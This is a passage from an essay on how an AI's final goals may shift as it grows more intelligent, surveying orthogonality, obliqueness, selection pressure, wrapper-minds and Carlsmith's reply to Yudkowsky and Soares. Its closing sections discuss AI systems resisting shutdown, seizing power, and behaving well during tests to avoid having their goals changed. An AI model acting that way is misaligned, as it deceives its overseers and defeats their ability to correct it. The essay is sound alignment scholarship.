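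That last remark points to a weakness in the argument, which assumes that the agent knows its goals and can tell which changes would alter them. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. The philosopher Nick Land proposes a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values. Gandhi can't work out how they would change without the extra intelligence the pill would give him. Bostrom's argument gives him a reason to take the pill and a reason to refuse it. Greater intelligence would help him achieve almost anything he wants now, but he might no longer want it afterwards.

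### A goal whose terms disappear

In 2024 Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis, which holds that an agent's values usually change as it becomes more intelligent, but that different agents can still end up with different values. She rejects two simpler views. One is that goals are orthogonal to intelligence, so that an agent could become more intelligent without any tendency for its goals to change. The other, which she calls diagonality, is that all agents would approach the same goals as they became more intelligent.

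One of her reasons is that an agent must represent its goal in terms of what it thinks exists. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that things burn because they contain a substance called phlogiston, which escapes in the flames. They thought charcoal was rich in phlogiston and that iron lost it by rusting. Imagine they had built a machine to collect as much phlogiston as possible. It piles up charcoal and keeps its iron dry. Eventually it works out that burning and rusting take in oxygen, and that phlogiston doesn't exist. Its original goal doesn't determine whether it should then keep collecting charcoal, switch to hydrogen (which some chemists had identified with phlogiston), collect anything that combines readily with oxygen, or conclude that it has nothing left to do.

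A defender of orthogonality can say that the machine only has to translate its goal into the new theory. Bostrom mentions this kind of translation in a footnote. A better theory usually has to agree with the old one wherever the old one worked, as Einstein's theory of gravity agrees closely with Newton's for slow objects in weak gravity. So a paperclip machine that learns about atoms will find that some arrangements of atoms still hold sheets of paper together. Taylor replies that nobody has found a satisfactory general method of translation, and that she would change her mind if somebody did.

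Both sides seem to be right about some goals. The concept of a paperclip still mostly makes sense in modern physics, whereas chemists have abandoned the concept of phlogiston. So how much a goal changes as an agent learns depends on how good the goal's original concepts were.

Taylor's other arguments start from the limits of real agents. A perfectly rational agent would have consistent preferences about everything, but no real agent could do the necessary calculations in a complicated world. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. A trader could keep offering it the drink it prefers to the one it has, and charge it a penny for each swap, forever. A more intelligent agent would notice this and stop, which would mean changing at least one of its preferences.

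The pressure to become consistent may be weak, though. Bostrom points out that an inconsistent agent loses little if it never meets a trader who exploits its inconsistency, and that staying inconsistent saves it some effort. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds that a person who wants to succeed usually has more useful things to do, such as taking a public speaking class, than remove inconsistencies.

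Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can substitute for each other. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. She would lose 10 points by getting soaked and 1 point by carrying an umbrella, so she expects to lose 2 points without the umbrella and 1 with it. Ben thinks the chance of rain is one in three, but anything that happens on a wet day matters half as much to him as to Ann. He expects to lose about 1.67 points without an umbrella and 0.83 with it. Every option is worth five-sixths as much to him as to Ann, so they always make the same choice.

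Yudkowsky's alien example relies on such an exchange, replacing a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about how to get rich. Taylor reasons that if values and beliefs are interchangeable, and beliefs obviously change with intelligence, then values probably change too. This doesn't follow in the umbrella case. If Ann and Ben both read an accurate forecast, each will revise the chance of rain and they will go on making the same choices, but neither has to change how much they mind getting wet. Taylor gives this argument less weight than the one about consistency.

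Her main model of a limited reasoner is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a kind of betting market among computer programs and settles the bets when a proof is found. Some claims can never be proved or refuted from the axioms, so their probabilities may end up almost anywhere, much as an agent might have any final goal. But the method can't identify these claims in advance, and it keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit whatever else it learns. So even the part that calculation can't settle keeps changing as calculation continues. A designer could add a separate, fixed goal to such a system, but the method itself doesn't separate a fixed part from a changing one.

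Taylor's rough guess is that values are only three degrees away from diagonal, though she admits that she isn't sure what question this answers.

### Would competition favour a love of intelligence?

Land thinks goals change in a particular direction as a system becomes more intelligent. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI system would tend to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities, because these help with nearly every goal. Land thinks these are the only final goals that matter. He argues that every final value in nature came from exaggerating something useful, and that a machine devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete any machine with any other purpose. He looks forward to this, even if it is bad for people.

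*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, develops Land's idea without his enthusiasm for human extinction. It accepts that a superintelligent paperclip machine is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, but argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition are unlikely to produce such a machine. A machine that wants paperclips has to preserve its idea of a paperclip every time it revises its physics, and keep caring about paperclips after it learns that it does so by accident. It also has to reject improvements to itself that would weaken this attachment. A rival that wants only more intelligence doesn't have to do any of this. The essay argues that intelligence is useful in nearly every way of life, unlike a claw, which helps an animal in only one.

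The essay's evidence from human beings is mixed. As people became more intelligent, their drives evidently extended to new objects, though the old ones kept most of their appeal. An ancestral urge to see the next valley may have grown into a desire to map radiation from the early universe, and people with brains shaped by hunting and mating built the Large Hadron Collider. But the physicists who work there still get hungry and fall in love.

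Bostrom's argument suggests an obvious reply to the essay. The paperclip machine can pursue intelligence as a means, studying physics and building computers now and making its paperclips later. The essay answers that this doesn't show whether the machine would last as well as its rivals. That depends on how much more it loses than they do by looking after its goal. Suppose two rival machines both double their resources every year, but the paperclip machine then loses 1% of its total each year to looking after its goal. After ten years it has about 90% as much as its rival, and after a hundred years about 37%, so even a small yearly loss matters if the competition lasts long enough.

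But preserving the goal need not take more resources as the machine grows. The machine could store its definition of a paperclip, along with the physics textbook that the definition relies on, and leave the translation until the race is over. The storage would take up an ever smaller share of its resources. Making sure that none of its improvements erased the goal might take more resources than the storage. The rival has similar problems, because it has to decide what counts as intelligence. For example, it has to decide whether one enormous mind is better than a billion clever ones, and whether a machine that is unbeatable at chess and useless at everything else counts for much.

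A machine that values intelligence for its own sake may also acquire more of it than it needs. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. A machine that kept intelligence it no longer needed would resemble the key-collecting agent.

In simulations by Sorg and colleagues, a reward for novelty, which makes an agent want a means for its own sake, was useful mainly to birds with limited foresight or poor information. If the same is true of wanting intelligence for its own sake, that desire should help most in agents too limited to see what intelligence is good for. A superintelligent agent would need it least, unless it had a badly mistaken picture of its world.

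One reader objected that ants are very successful without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This is a fair answer about control, but in giving it the author gives up the more general claim that competition favours intelligence.

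The essay gives more weight to another objection, which draws on Bostrom's idea of a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can decide what happens to the whole world. A paperclip machine would have to win only once to reach this position, and competition would then stop. The essay replies that a singleton would still need a great deal of intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. These needs give the machine reasons to stay intelligent, but no reason to give up paperclips. Competition would start again only if its descendants came to differ from one another, which depends largely on how accurately the machine could copy its goal.

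The essay lists findings that would count against its argument. One is that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. Researchers could begin to test this in small simulated worlds, much as Singh and colleagues compared thousands of rewards.

### Does every means become an end?

*Artificial Will*, a chapter on Nietzsche and AI, reaches a conclusion close to Land's without relying on competition. It argues that any intelligent system can achieve its goals only through means such as improving its thinking, being creative and acquiring resources, which Nietzsche called power. Because willing anything requires these means, the chapter concludes that every intelligent system must have them built in as fundamental drives. It argues that Bostrom overlooks how every chosen goal already involves the pursuit of means, as does the philosopher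 Reza Negarestani, who thinks that a true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals indefinitely.

Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's phrase "AI drives" because an agent can pursue something as a means to its goals without having a drive for it. Filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their goals by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns. An observer can predict that an agent will pursue a means that serves nearly every end. To show that the agent also has a drive for it, the observer would have to find that the agent keeps pursuing it when it no longer helps.

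Means sometimes become ends. Lorenz reads Plato as saying that appetite comes to love money through habit. Evolution made pain matter to children who know nothing about reproduction. In each case, the means became an end because of how a particular creature learned or evolved. *Artificial Will* would need similar evidence about artificial systems, which the idea of willing alone can't provide.

The argument also leaves open how much of the means an agent will want. Someone making a pot of tea needs water, but only a potful. (Bostrom has a worrying exception. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might use ever more resources to check that it had really made 32, if it had nothing better to do with them. Even so, it would want the resources only for the sake of the paperclips.)

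### The dispute over fixed goals

Bostrom's argument about protecting goals applies to an agent that already has a definite final goal. The blogger nostalgebraist calls such an agent a wrapper-mind, because its fixed goal surrounds its other abilities like a wrapper. Nostalgebraist doubts that real intelligence takes this form. Human abilities seem to be general tools that people can use for different purposes, without a single goal that governs them all. People can also ask whether a purpose is worth having. A wrapper-mind would have to be able to reflect on everything except its own goal, and it isn't obvious why a mind so good at reflection wouldn't question its goal too.

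Thane Ruthenis replies in *In Defense of Wrapper Minds* that training pushes agents towards fixed goals even if intelligence itself doesn't. He accepts that a simple environment doesn't require such goals. A calculator does arithmetic without any goal, and in a richer environment a collection of learned tendencies, like the shards of shard theory, may suffice. But if training is varied enough, no collection of ready-made tendencies can cover every situation, so the agent must be able to produce new ones. Training will favour agents whose new tendencies earn reward, and Ruthenis concludes that whatever produces them must aim at what training rewards and be able to overrule older tendencies that no longer work.

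He then argues that training will remove the agent's other goals. In some situations resources will be so scarce that any distraction makes the agent fail, and each failure leads to a correction. After many corrections, the agent should come to pursue the rewarded goal as hard as it can.

One objection to Ruthenis's argument was that a clever agent with a different goal could earn the same score by pursuing the rewarded goal during training as a means to its own. One critic also found the argument close to a tautology, because if an agent turned out to have a different goal, Ruthenis could always say that its training hadn't been varied enough. Another pointed out that even if a perfectly adapted agent could exist, training might have no way to produce it. A further objection was that an agent with many competing tendencies could use its ability to invent new ones as a tool, just as people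 use their ability to plan, without that ability controlling its behavior.

Ruthenis concedes that humans aren't wrapper-minds, though he thinks they can act like them when it is useful. He expects training to move agents toward being wrapper-minds but often to stop partway, leaving them with an imperfect substitute for the intended goal. His example is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes, which learned to seek something that tended to go with cheese. He thinks that with enough variety in training, it would have learned to seek cheese itself, even in an alien maze.

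The CoinRun results support him on this point, since slightly more varied training helped a great deal. But they concern what the agent pursues, and an agent can reliably pursue coins without having a separate, unchangeable goal. Varied training can also favour an agent that takes on whatever goal its current task requires. Any fixed goal such an agent has may be no more specific than "do what this task calls for".

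Bostrom's argument also leaves unclear what an agent would protect if it had no definite final goal. One of the agent's tendencies might lead it to resist a change that another would lead it to welcome.

### Simpler values

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, expects reflection to make values simpler and more systematic. For example, a woman might start with separate convictions about keeping promises, telling the truth and helping strangers. After thinking about them for years, she decides that they are all ways of making people's lives go better. She may then break a promise she would once have kept, if keeping it would make people's lives worse. Similarly, Taylor notes that people who think hard about risk are more likely to conclude that most of us turn down too many favourable bets.

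Ngo argues that a system's representations will become more compressed as it becomes more intelligent, because a good theory replaces a long list of facts with a few principles. Goals are representations too, so he expects them to become more compressed as well. The simplest goals might be to fill the universe with copies of some tiny pattern, which writers on AI risk call a squiggle. If Ngo is right, a goal that looks very like a blind drive could result from a great deal of reflection, rather than being left over from before the system could reflect. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts nearly the opposite, that capable systems will develop more abstract motives that depend more on context.

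Critics objected that a better theory of the world lets an agent describe its goal in a new way but gives it no reason to simplify the goal itself. Ngo answered that goals and beliefs aren't cleanly separate. He said that in people, wanting something often seems much the same as being deeply convinced that it would be good, and that he notices his own mind trying to simplify his moral goals as it simplifies his beliefs.

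A harder objection to answer is that more intelligent creatures also represent more things. A dog is more intelligent than a single-celled organism and has more complicated goals, and Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Each of his ideas about mathematics may be more compressed than other people's, but he has far more of them. So Ngo's process could simplify every old goal while the number of goals kept growing. For example, the woman with one principle about people's lives may find, on further thought, that lives can go well in more ways than she had supposed.

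### Strange drives and safe behaviour

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high scores in training. In Carlsmith's account of their argument, such a system would most want a world that people would consider worthless, and a superintelligent system could create it. They compare these drives with human tastes. People turned out to like ice cream once they had the technology to make it, but someone watching early humans eat could not easily have predicted this.

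Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, thinks the drives may be less strange than this. Evolution couldn't have made people want to spread their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. Language models learn from human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to behave well. A system can understand honesty without caring about it, but training can at least use a concept the system already has.

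His main reply assumes that the motives really are alien. He accepts that if a system pursued slightly wrong values as hard as it could, the result would probably be terrible. But he thinks developers should instead build a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist people who want to switch it off. The safety of such a system depends more on how it judges possible actions than on its idea of the best possible future. An honest person, for example, refuses to tell a lie now even if she predicts that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimize the total number of lies.

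Carlsmith imagines two systems that both refuse to lie in training. One has the human concept of honesty, and the other has a slightly different concept, which he calls "schmonesty". The two would act differently in some odd situations, but that doesn't mean the second would lie to take power. Two honest people may disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases, and we can still trust both of them to keep a company's accounts. Similarly, a program may recognise cats in a very unhuman way and make mistakes no person would, yet label nearly all the photographs it receives correctly. Drawing the most catlike picture possible would require a much more exact idea of a cat, but Carlsmith thinks rejecting dangerous actions is more like labelling photographs.

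The analogy shows a gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a system that would behave strangely in some imaginable situation won't necessarily seize power in a situation it will actually face. But photographs don't try to get past the program that labels them. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system told to make money without lying might look for ways to gain power that don't quite count as lies, and the harder it pursued the money, the more it would test the boundaries of its concept of lying. A large change in its picture of the world could also make it unclear how its old concept of lying applies, which is the same problem the phlogiston machine has.

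Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent system would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith answers that developers might make a system more intelligent only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm. They could then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom, so they wouldn't have to assume that its motives had stayed the same as it became more intelligent.

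This plan depends on tests that reveal how the system will behave later. If the system already had an ambitious final goal, then by Bostrom's argument it would have a reason to behave well during the tests, so that nobody would change the goal. Carlsmith is very worried about this. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which would have fewer ways to do harm and could help with safety research. He thinks that relying on strange motives to restrain machines more intelligent than people is extremely dangerous, and that developers should try very hard to avoid having to do so.
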